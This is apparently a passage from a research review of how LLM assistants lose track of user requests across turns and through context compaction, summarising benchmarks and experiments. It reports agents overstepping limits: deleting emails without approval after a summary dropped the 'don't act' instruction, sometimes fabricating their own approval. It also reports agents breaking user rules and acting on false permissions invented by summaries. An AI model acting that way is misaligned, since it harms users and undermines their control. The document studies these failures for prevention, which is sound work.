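Another explanation for the same failures is that the model can do the task but misreads what the user wants. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that when a user adds a detail without correcting the previous answer, models tend to assume the answer was acceptable. If the assistant has just counted logins and the analyst writes "only the last 90 days", it may conclude that logins are fine and that she wants a shorter period.

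Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that listeners commonly accept a description by letting the conversation move on, so a speaker can often fairly infer agreement when the listener doesn't object. The simulated user in these tests doesn't follow that convention, since it reveals the next fact whether or not the last answer was good. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from an unusually passive user. But real users also let mistakes pass, and an assistant that treats their silence as agreement will build on those mistakes.

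Liu, Zhu and colleagues split the chance of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $I$ is a possible intention, $P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model interprets the conversation $C$ as expressing that intention, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability that it then produces the response $R$. A model that understands half of the requests, and writes the right query for 95% of those, will succeed about 48% of the time, not counting lucky guesses.

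To improve the first step, the researchers added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request instead of the conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete requests (though the four task scores behind this figure average 91%), 48.5% in conversation, and 72.6% with the mediator. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation raised it only to 56.5%. Evidently, having the facts available is not enough if the model doesn't work out how they fit together.

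This benchmark doesn't support the paper's further claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. By the last turn the simulated user has supplied every fact, and models do well when they get the same facts as a list. The mediator works from the conversation and a few general rules, one of which is to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. A better-trained assistant could learn to do the same.

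*Found in Conversation* (2026) gives some evidence that training can help models follow requests whose details arrive gradually. The method teaches models to wait for all the details, then answer as if they had received everything at once. After tests on five models, the paper calls failures on such requests "largely closeable".

The claim is more convincing when the request really is incomplete. If the analyst has never thought about refunds, the assistant can't tell from the transcript what she would decide, however well it is trained. It has to ask her or tell her what it assumed.

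### Building a changing request backwards

In the tests described so far, users only add facts, but the analyst also changed 90 days to 30. *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025), an early study of such changes, found that four models often failed to follow requests that users modified partway through, and that GPT-4 did worse than the older GPT-3.5.

Tests of this kind are expensive to build because someone has to work out the right answer after the changes. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* avoids the expense by starting from the last turn. Suppose an existing benchmark contains the question "How many UK customers bought something in the last 30 days?" together with the correct answer. That question becomes the user's final request, and GPT 5.1 invents a history that leads up to it. The user's messages might be:

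1. List the customers who bought something in the last 90 days.
2. Sorry, I meant 30 days.
3. I forgot to say that I only need the UK ones.
4. Actually, just give me the number.

In Tack, Laban and Neville's terms, the second message is a revision, the third reveals a detail, and the fourth is a function switch. After the fourth message, the request is exactly the original question, so the original answer is still correct and the benchmark's checker can mark the response without a person or a judge model.

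This works only if the invented history doesn't change the final question. The researchers accept an invented value only if it replaces a single detail that the user can later correct. They reject an invented earlier task if its details would change the final answer.

The checker marks only the last turn. A model that listed the wrong customers after the second message and then recovered would get full marks, even if a real user had already sent that list to her manager. The scripted user also never objects to a bad answer, so the test can't measure how well a model responds to complaints.

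### Changing the task and changing a value

The main experiment used each kind of change twice, for six changes over up to seven turns. GPT 5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The researchers also tested each kind separately.

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole request at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
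| Reveals details twice | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Revises a detail twice | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Switches task twice | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Does all of these | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

In maths and database queries, GPT 5.5's scores fell by only two or three points after two revisions, but by 11.5 and 15 points after two switches. This is fairly reassuring for the analyst's change from 90 days to 30. Asking for "the same thing, but as a chart of average spending" is riskier, since the assistant has to keep the 30-day rule while changing what it calculates.

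Tack, Laban and Neville describe switches as consistently the hardest change, but in web research GPT 5.5 had much more trouble with details revealed one at a time. In the database test, scores were higher with all six changes together than with two switches alone, but this means little because the test had only 100 questions, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of about 4.6 points. The programming test had only 50 problems, so each was worth two points.

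The number of changes affected accuracy more than the length of the conversation did. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% in maths after a four-turn conversation with three changes. Extending that conversation to seven turns by repeating some of the user's messages left the score at 87.5%, but a seven-turn conversation with six changes lowered it to 82.0%. Reasoning step by step didn't help, since GPT 5.1 scored 83.0% on the six-change test without it and 82.0% with it.

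Models did worse when the user switched tasks and then added details or corrections than when they had to answer immediately after the switch. They could often pick up the new task but had trouble combining what the user said before the switch with what she said afterwards. Evaluators should therefore check both the first output after a switch and the outputs a few turns later.

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored 72%, 84% and 56% on the original programming problems, and all three scored 0% after six changes. These scores are easy to misread because each agent could make at most 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test, and the paper reports that several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached this limit and timed out. In the traces the researchers examined, fewer than 4 calls in 100 ran or edited code, and the rest looked through files.

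Such a zero shows that the agent didn't finish, but it is weak evidence of what the agent thought the user wanted. The call budgets also differed. DeepSeek V3.2 could make 200 calls per turn and scored 76% with and without the changes. But the type of change also mattered. GPT 5.1 scored 62% with two revisions and 0% with two switches, with the same limit for both.

### Knowing the request and acting on it

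A model may give a wrong final answer because it has lost track of what the user wants, or because it has kept track of this but still does something else. Two of Tack, Laban and Neville's experiments help distinguish these failures.

In the first, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after every turn of the maths conversations, and a judge model compared each statement with the script.

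| Changes in the conversation | Current request stated correctly | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two reveals | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Two revisions | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Two switches | 82.0% | 87.0% |

Under switches, the model misstated the request at least as often as it got the final answer wrong, so losing track of the request could account for the whole loss in maths. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the statements cover every turn and the answers only the last one. The judge may also have failed some statements for leaving out a detail that the model later used correctly.

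In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT 5.5 a correct restatement of the request at every turn, with only the latest values. On database questions with two switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a single message, which suggests that losing track of the request was not the only problem.

The restatement recovered two-thirds of the loss. The model may have lost the remaining five points by failing to act on a request that was in its context, though with 100 questions the difference could also be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation given that Zhang and colleagues gave their model the exact list of requirements in force and closed less than half of the gap.

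In experiments by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave the facts over several turns, and 76.6% when the user also restated them all at the end. It scored 90.9% when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. Even after the restatement, the earlier turns apparently biased the model towards its previous answers.

An evaluator can use the same two steps on a real project. If the assistant misstates the current definition, the analyst should correct it. If it states the definition correctly but the query is wrong, another reminder may not be enough. She will probably do better to start a new conversation with all her requirements in one message, as Laban and colleagues also advise.

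Developers can also train models on changing requests, or have software keep a record of the user's goals and constraints beside the conversation. Tack, Laban and Neville trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on changing maths requests for fewer than 50 steps. Its accuracy on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, with no loss on single messages. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) reports that with such a record, GPT-5.5's average score on simulated shop-support tasks rose modestly, from 77.5% to 80.5%.

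### When a user withdraws part of a database request

TIDE-Bench is closer to the analyst's own work. It turns each of 514 database questions into three conversations, for 1,542 in total. In the first, the opening question is ambiguous in two connected ways. In the second, the user withdraws or replaces part of a clear request after seeing the model's first query. The third has both the ambiguity and the change. Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, tested 12 models, which could ask a simulated user questions before writing a query.

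They measured separately whether a model registered the user's change and whether its revised query returned the right results. When the opening request was clear, every model registered at least 94.9% of the changes. But only 45.5% to 55.4% of the revised queries were correct, depending on the model.

A model gets credit for registering a change if anything in its first query is missing from its second. If the analyst says "include customers outside the UK" and the assistant removes the 30-day filter instead, it still gets credit. The 94.9% figure therefore mainly shows that models nearly always alter or remove something, and the two measures don't support the conclusion that models notice changes and then mishandle half of them.

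The questions are also hard without any changes. While checking their materials, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the original, complete questions, and it answered 51.2% correctly. That model isn't one of the 12, and the check included some questions that were left out of the benchmark. Even so, a score of about half may be close to what such models achieve on these questions without any changes.

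Comparing the second and third conversations gives better evidence, because the user makes the same change in both and the correct final query is the same. The models' accuracy on the revised queries was 6 to 12 percentage points lower when the conversation had started with an ambiguous question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 43.0%.

Ten of the 12 models had the most trouble when the user removed a filter, even though this leaves the simplest query. Liu and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to work out which requirement the user is withdrawing. Another possible explanation is that the questions with removed filters were harder to begin with, since each database question came with only one kind of change.

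The models were much worse at noticing ambiguity. Although instructed to ask about anything unclear, every model asked about both ambiguities in fewer than 5% of conversations. Asking more often didn't solve this. When ambiguity was the only complication, Qwen2.5-72B asked at least one question in 60.1% of conversations but covered both ambiguities in 1.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 9.7% and 0.6%.

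Claude still had the highest accuracy on these ambiguous questions, at 35.9%, so a model can do relatively well by guessing. A user who cares only about the right number may prefer that to a string of questions. But even when a guess is correct, the user doesn't know that the model made an assumption, and she can't tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

### A guess that survives a correct revision

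The "disappointing seasons" conversation described earlier shows how such a guess can persist after a revision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B resolved the first ambiguity as the benchmark intended, by counting all games rather than only away games. They missed the second ambiguity and, without asking, judged each basketball coach by the coach's own record instead of the team's full-season record.

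Suppose a team changes coach during a season in which it wins 35 games and loses 47. The first coach wins 12 and loses 30, and the second wins 23 and loses 17. Both coaches had a disappointing season if judged by the team's record, but only the first did if each is judged by their own. The models' list leaves out the second coach, and the user can't tell from the list that anyone is missing.

When she then removed the 2000–2010 limit, both models changed only the date filter, as an assistant should for a narrow revision. But the unexamined choice now affects every season in the database, and her request for more years can look like approval of the whole query.

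The choice of record is an unstated assumption, not drift, so TIDE-Bench can mark it wrong only because it fixes the intended reading in advance. A real user, if asked, might have preferred the coach's own record. Restating everything the user had said wouldn't have corrected the query, because none of her messages specified which record to use.

An evaluator can find guesses like this by tracing each condition in the query back to something the user said. The date filter comes from the analyst's first message, but nothing she wrote explains why the query uses the coach's record. This check works less well for choices that leave no condition behind. The query counts refunded orders because it has no filter to exclude them, and it will still count them after a correct change from 90 days to 30. To find that choice, the evaluator has to run the query on a customer with a refunded order and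 ask the analyst whether the result is what she wants.

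## What is lost when a conversation is summarised

In most tests so far, the user's instructions stayed in the model's context even when the model failed to follow them. But once a summary replaces the earlier conversation, the assistant may have only the summary's wording of the analyst's definition of "active customer".

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the conversation reaches a set length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

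$$\ell(H^t) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H^t)$ is the length of the history at turn $t$, $L_{\max}$ is the most the model can hold, and $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction. If a model holds 128,000 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000. Coding tools usually wait until the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Compaction can also start much earlier. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

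The software then has a model, usually the one doing the work, summarise the history. Anthropic's default prompt requests anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, uses a prompt that includes a heading for constraints and preferences.

The software then replaces the old history with the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the original 100,000-token histories, so a conversation as long as a novel became about a page.

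The assistant works from this summary until the context fills up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the next summary as

$$S_t = C(S_{t-1}, \Delta_t)$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $\Delta_t$ is the conversation since then and $C$ is the summarising model. The original messages aren't in the formula. If the first summary omits the gift-card ruling, the second can include it only if the analyst repeats it or the assistant finds it in a file. Small risks add up, too. A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each summary has only a 35% chance of surviving ten.

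Recent messages also lose influence when they are summarised. Min and colleagues measured how far a model's choice of next action differed from its choice with the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the latest messages stayed verbatim, 0.233 when they were summarised and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, summarising preserved only about 40% of the messages' effect. That is a concern if compaction happens just after the analyst switches from 90 days to 30.

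### Why exclusions matter to a definition

"Bought something in the last 30 days" describes who is in the group, while "gift-card redemptions don't count" and "never count logins" specify what doesn't qualify someone. A summary that keeps only the first rule still looks correct.

In the earlier sample of 20 customers, if the summary omits the gift-card ruling, 2 of the 18 decided cases (11%) change from excluded to undecided. If the assistant then includes those customers, it will seem to be settling an open question. But the analyst has already answered that question, so including them is drift, not a silent assumption.

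Some exclusions also leave no trace in the work. The assistant can reopen last week's query and find the 30-day filter, but a query that correctly ignores logins doesn't show that the analyst told it not to count them, and an untouched file doesn't show that she wanted it left alone. If the summary omits those instructions, the assistant may have no other record of them.

### The inbox experiment

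In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly began deleting a Meta employee's email after compaction. Wang and colleagues tested the same situation in an experiment. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest which of 460 emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox was too long for the agent to finish before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to keep going but never approved a deletion.

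Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they come from 20 runs that the researchers each continued with five different messages, such as "Continue" and "Go on". By the formula used for Sato's trials, no deletions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Chance is still a poor explanation for a rise to 30 in 100.

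When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling its own approval and went ahead. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting. This may be partly because a summary can change how the task is framed as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam.

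### Inserting constraints and looking for them later

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure such losses more widely. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and inserted each one into 50 long histories in each of three settings: ordinary chats, work with software tools, and online research. In the main test, the constraint came at the end of the user's first message.

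After compaction, the researchers measured retention and compliance. To measure retention, they had a judge model read the summary and decide whether it still contained the constraint. To measure compliance, they gave another model the summary and a question with two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. If the constraint was to use metric units, for example, the question might be how tall Mount Everest is, with one answer in metres and one in feet.

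On average, 17% of constraints were retained, which matches the unweighted average of 24 results from eight compaction methods in three settings. The results range from 0% to 98%. Two methods that cut or filter text instead of writing a summary kept almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0% of constraints in research histories but 6.7% in chats, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

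The position of the constraint made a large difference. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Retention reached about 90% in that setting when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. The analyst can therefore make her definition more likely to survive by restating it shortly before compaction, if the software warns her.

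### Effective retention

A model sometimes picks the compliant response without having seen the constraint. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues calculate effective retention:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{comp}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{ub}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{comp}}$ is compliance after compaction, $\bar{c}_{\text{full}}$ is compliance with the full history when nobody stated the constraint, and $\bar{c}_{\text{ub}}$ is compliance when the researchers add the constraint after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use setting, these were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

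$$\text{ER} = \frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{12.4}{52.2} \approx 23.8\%$$

The raw score of 58.5% makes it look as if most of the constraint's effect survived, when less than a quarter did.

But this formula overstates the loss caused by compaction. Even with the full history, which included the constraint, the model complied only 65.1% of the time, because models also fail to follow old instructions in long, unsummarised conversations. The constraint raised compliance by 19 points with the full history and by 12.4 points after compaction, so 65% of its effect remained. When a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered the questions, compliance was higher with the summary (59.8%) than with the full history (45.7%). Effective retention fairly measures how far the assistant is from following the rule, but the full-history score is the better baseline for measuring the damage from summarising.

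Small values of effective retention also mean little, because keeping only the last five turns of the chats gave a value of 5.1% even though it preserved none of the constraints. Shortening the context probably changes some answers by itself.

### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues also tested storing constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The software then attaches the list to every summary, so the summarising model never rewrites it.

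The list captured between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the setting, and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summarising model to preserve the user's rules helped much less. In the chats, where the list worked least well, that request raised retention to 24.8% for one model and 37.6% for another.

The results may not apply to definitions. The extracting model keeps an instruction only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and it leaves out background facts that don't imply a rule. It could leave out "Active means bought something in the last 90 days" on both grounds. The described procedure also adds rules without removing old ones, so after the analyst's revision the list might contain both the 90-day and the 30-day definitions. The retention score doesn't fall if the list contains rules the user never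 set.

### What stronger models leave out

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in long programming tasks with more capable models. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The opening message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and make the work your own.

The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

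Those differences probably explain part of the rise over time. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run and Claude about five, so most of the late summaries come from the models that omit more. Suppose one model averages 0.5 omitted rules per summary throughout a run and another averages 2.7. If they write equal numbers of first summaries but only the second model reaches a tenth, the combined average rises from 1.6 to 2.7 even though neither model has got worse.

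The researchers also looked at SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and had Claude Sonnet 5 extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied. The same model then checked whether the next summary kept each constraint. Overall, 81% were kept, but the losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

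| Kind of constraint | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps the information needed to continue the work, and that the work can continue without a rule about what to avoid, though not correctly. If the same pattern holds outside programming, a summary is much more likely to omit the analyst's instruction never to count logins than her request for a chart.

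With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the estimated loss rose from 19% to 24.5%. The two judges agreed on 88.8% of constraints. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.681. Both judges found the fewest losses among feature requirements, but they disagreed about whether process instructions or scope exclusions were lost most often. The sample had only 39 process instructions, so the small difference between those two groups means little.

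The 81% also covers just one summary. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 unusual project decisions, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three, into an 88-turn conversation. Of these, 91% were still correct after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model went back to common defaults without giving any sign that something was missing.

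Asking the model directly can expose a loss like this. In a separate test, Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise 2,000 facts about drugs, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the other 60%. After each compaction, an evaluator can ask what "active customer" means and what doesn't count as one. If the answer leaves out an exclusion, the summary has probably lost it.

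### Whether the assistant breaks a missing rule

Omitting a rule from a summary does no harm if the rule never comes up again. Salle and colleagues found that half of the rules missing from the SWE-chat summaries never did. Of the rules that did come up, agents broke 7 of the 24 that were missing (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries kept (19%). In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. Both differences could be due to chance.

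*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence by changing the summary itself. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. Seven models always obeyed when they had the full history, but they broke the rule in 30% of runs after the history was summarised. One model, GLM-5.1, broke it in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

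These rates are high partly because Chen always followed up with a forbidden request and kept the summaries short. But they show that the missing sentence can cause the violation. Violations rose most for arbitrary company policies, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway. The analyst's definition is closer to a company policy, since nothing in a model's training would lead it to choose 30 days and exclude gift cards.

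The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An otherwise reliable assistant can therefore break the rules because the software uses another model to write summaries, so an evaluator should check which model writes them.

Chen also found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software didn't compact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. If the analyst's software has a field for standing instructions that isn't compacted, that is a better place for her definition than the chat.

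### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

The two headline figures come from very different tests.

| | Wang and colleagues: 17% kept | Salle and colleagues: 81% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 15 that the researchers wrote and inserted | 269 that users stated themselves |
| Conversations | Mostly separate conversations joined together | Real coding sessions |
| Summaries | Mostly from smaller open models | From the models used in Claude Code |
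| Judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

No experiment changes these factors one at a time, but Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using complete records of an agent's work. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial constraints and joined-up conversations can't explain most of the gap.

The mix of constraints explains more of the gap. Over a third of Salle and colleagues' sample is feature requirements, which usually survive, while Wang and colleagues concentrate on rules about how to do the work. Only about 64% of the process instructions and scope exclusions in SWE-chat survived. Comparing that figure with 28.6% reduces the gap from 64 percentage points to about 35.

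The summarising model could account for all of the rest. In ProgramBench, given the same rules and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 83% of the rules in each summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept about 9%. The judges probably matter less, since switching judges changed the SWE-chat estimate by only 5.5 points and Wang and colleagues' judge agreed with a person on all 50 summaries checked. For an evaluator assessing another product, looking at the summaries it writes about the user's own rules is safer than applying either figure.

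### Definitions that are reworded rather than dropped

Neither study measured whether a surviving rule kept its exact meaning. Wang and colleagues told their judge to accept a constraint "even if paraphrased or shortened". Salle and colleagues' judge could mark a constraint as contradicted, but did so for only 3 of the 269, and they counted those as lost. A summary that changed "bought something in the last 30 days" to "active in the last 30 days" might pass both tests, even though the new wording would count logins again.

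Nobody seems to have tracked how the wording of a user's definition changes through repeated summaries, but there is evidence that such changes happen. In a real case from *Slipstream*, a coding agent had to remove a function from one file and leave another file untouched. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their tests to omissions, and the rest involved altered or invented content.

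Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for permissions and restrictions that summaries had added without support. With two small open models on invented office and programming tasks, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an unsupported restriction, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. These rates are minimums, because the AI readers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged. In an earlier set of tasks, eight of the nine false permissions either extended an approval for deleting one record to other records or treated a pending request as approved.

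Such errors can change what the agent does. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The cases are few, but they closely resemble what could happen if a summary turned an exception for one business account into a rule for all of them.

Summaries of other kinds of text also tend to broaden what they report. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries of research as in summaries by people. A summary can also attach an exception to the wrong thing. In an example from *When Less is More* (2026), "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes a statement that Thorin is funny and the dwarves aren't. The right names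 are still there, so a check for key words would miss the error.

Repeatedly rewriting a text can turn small changes into large ones. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load hit a car became one about a car that received compensation after a rock hit it. Each translation started from the previous one, so earlier changes carried forward. The study tested translation rather than summarising, and newer models would probably do better.

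*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared notes written in a single pass with notes rewritten repeatedly. GPT-5.4 wrote notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without help. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, but when it revised them after each puzzle, it could solve only 10 by the tenth round. This was partly because rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied.

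Those notes contained lessons for solving puzzles, not a user's definitions, but "gift-card redemptions don't count" is the same sort of condition. Software that keeps the original conversation could go back to the analyst's own words each time it writes a summary, so that an error in one summary isn't copied into the next.

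## Checking outputs against a record of commitments

Software that keeps the user's commitments in a separate list, as in the compaction tests, can also use that list to check the assistant's work. The software updates the list after each message, and a checker compares every output with the entries still in force. The query that counts logins in week five would fail this check even if a summary had dropped the 30-day rule and the analyst hadn't looked at the query.

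### How DRIFT-Bench checks an answer

DRIFT-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, applies this method to puzzles in which every rule is exact. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested four open-weight models on 816 problems, split equally among logic grids, scheduling and seating. In logic grids, the model matches four people with attributes such as a pet and a profession. In scheduling, it assigns times and durations to activities, and in seating, it places six to eight people around a table. The user adds one to three rules per turn for four to ten turns, and the model gives a complete solution after each turn.

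An extractor turns the user's new rules into formal constraints and adds them to the ledger, $L_t$. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests the ledger. $\text{SAT}(L_t)$ means that at least one solution satisfies every entry. To test the model's answer $A_t$, the software rewrites it as constraints, $\Phi(A_t)$, and adds them to the ledger:

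$$\text{Satisfies}(A_t, L_t) = \text{SAT}(L_t \cup \Phi(A_t))$$

The two tests give three outcomes.

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Consistent | $\text{SAT}(L_t) \wedge \text{Satisfies}(A_t, L_t)$ |
| Satisfiable drift | $\text{SAT}(L_t) \wedge \neg\text{Satisfies}(A_t, L_t)$ |
| Contradiction | $\neg\text{SAT}(L_t)$ |

Suppose a user wants to fit three meetings into four slots, with no two in the same slot, and gives one rule per message:

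1. The sales review comes before the planning meeting.
2. The product demo can't be in slot 1.
3. Planning is in slot 2.

The model puts planning in slot 2, the review in slot 3 and the demo in slot 4. The ledger is satisfiable, because the review could go in slot 1 and the demo in slot 3. But there is no solution once Z3 adds the model's placements, because they put the review after planning. This is satisfiable drift, and a checker that only tested whether the user's rules were consistent with each other would miss it.

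If the user then says that the review must be in slot 3, the ledger itself becomes unsatisfiable. The new rule conflicts with the first and third together, and removing any one of the three would resolve the conflict. These three rules form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. The subset leaves out the demo rule, so an evaluator knows which three rules to ask the user about.

Kawada uses "drift" more broadly than this report does, because the term there includes rules that the model never followed. In one seating problem, Qwen3-8B put Charlie next to Frank in its reply to the message that ruled this out. Two turns later, it moved Karen out of the seat the user had given her in the first message. Both answers violate a satisfiable ledger, but only the second suggests that the model lost track of an earlier commitment.

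### A ledger helps little unless someone checks it

Kawada compared models without a ledger, models with a ledger in the prompt, and models that also got up to two more attempts when a check failed. The table shows the share of turns on which the answer satisfied all the rules the user had given so far.

| Model | No ledger | Ledger in the prompt | Ledger, checks and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
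| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% |

Adding a ledger without checking answers against it lowered accuracy for two of the four models. Kawada suggests that the ledger, which could take up 3,000 tokens, left less room for reasoning. Extraction errors may also have contributed, since the prompt told the model to treat every entry as settled.

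Other studies also find that models can have an accurate record of the rules and still break them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) introduces a separate benchmark named DriftBench, in which models develop ideas under a fixed brief. Their final restatements of the brief were 97.3% accurate, yet several models broke requirements they could restate. An automated auditor classed some runs as drifting, and in 72% of those it first flagged a problem by turn 2, so an evaluator should start checking with the first outputs.

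In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to list which formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. For the kinds of rules it was trained on, the whole list was correct on 92% of turns. But the model obeyed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0% before training. Further training on pairs of good and bad replies cut this to 4.2% without making the lists more accurate.

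In Kawada's experiment, the retries came with a message naming the type of failure, plus the minimal unsatisfiable subset if the ledger was contradictory. With gpt-oss-20b, retries produced about 850 more correct answers than the ledger alone, but the ledger was contradictory only twice across all attempts, so nearly all the gain must have come from retries without these subsets. A plain request to check the answer again might have worked just as well.

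### What the remaining errors show

After the retries, between 98.1% and 100% of the remaining errors were satisfiable drift, depending on the model. Kawada concludes that models "rarely contradict themselves" but keep forgetting. The benchmark's design nearly guarantees that contradictions will be rare, because it only includes rules compatible with the earlier ones. A correct ledger is therefore always satisfiable, and any contradiction points to an extraction error. Real users give conflicting instructions, so contradictions may be much more common in their projects.

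The result is stronger evidence for checking answers against the ledger. All 3,970 of Qwen3-8B's remaining wrong answers contradicted its ledger, as did 2,115 of gpt-oss-120b's 2,117. Checking only whether the ledger was internally consistent would have missed almost all of them.

Correcting the answers was much harder. On turns where an answer had conflicted with the ledger, Qwen3-8B ended with a correct one only 4.0% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b 33.3%. The message didn't identify the broken rules, so Kawada proposes listing them:

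$$\mathcal{V}_t = \{c \in L_t : \neg\text{SAT}(\{c\} \cup \Phi(A_t))\}$$

In the meeting example, the list would contain only the rule that the review comes before planning.

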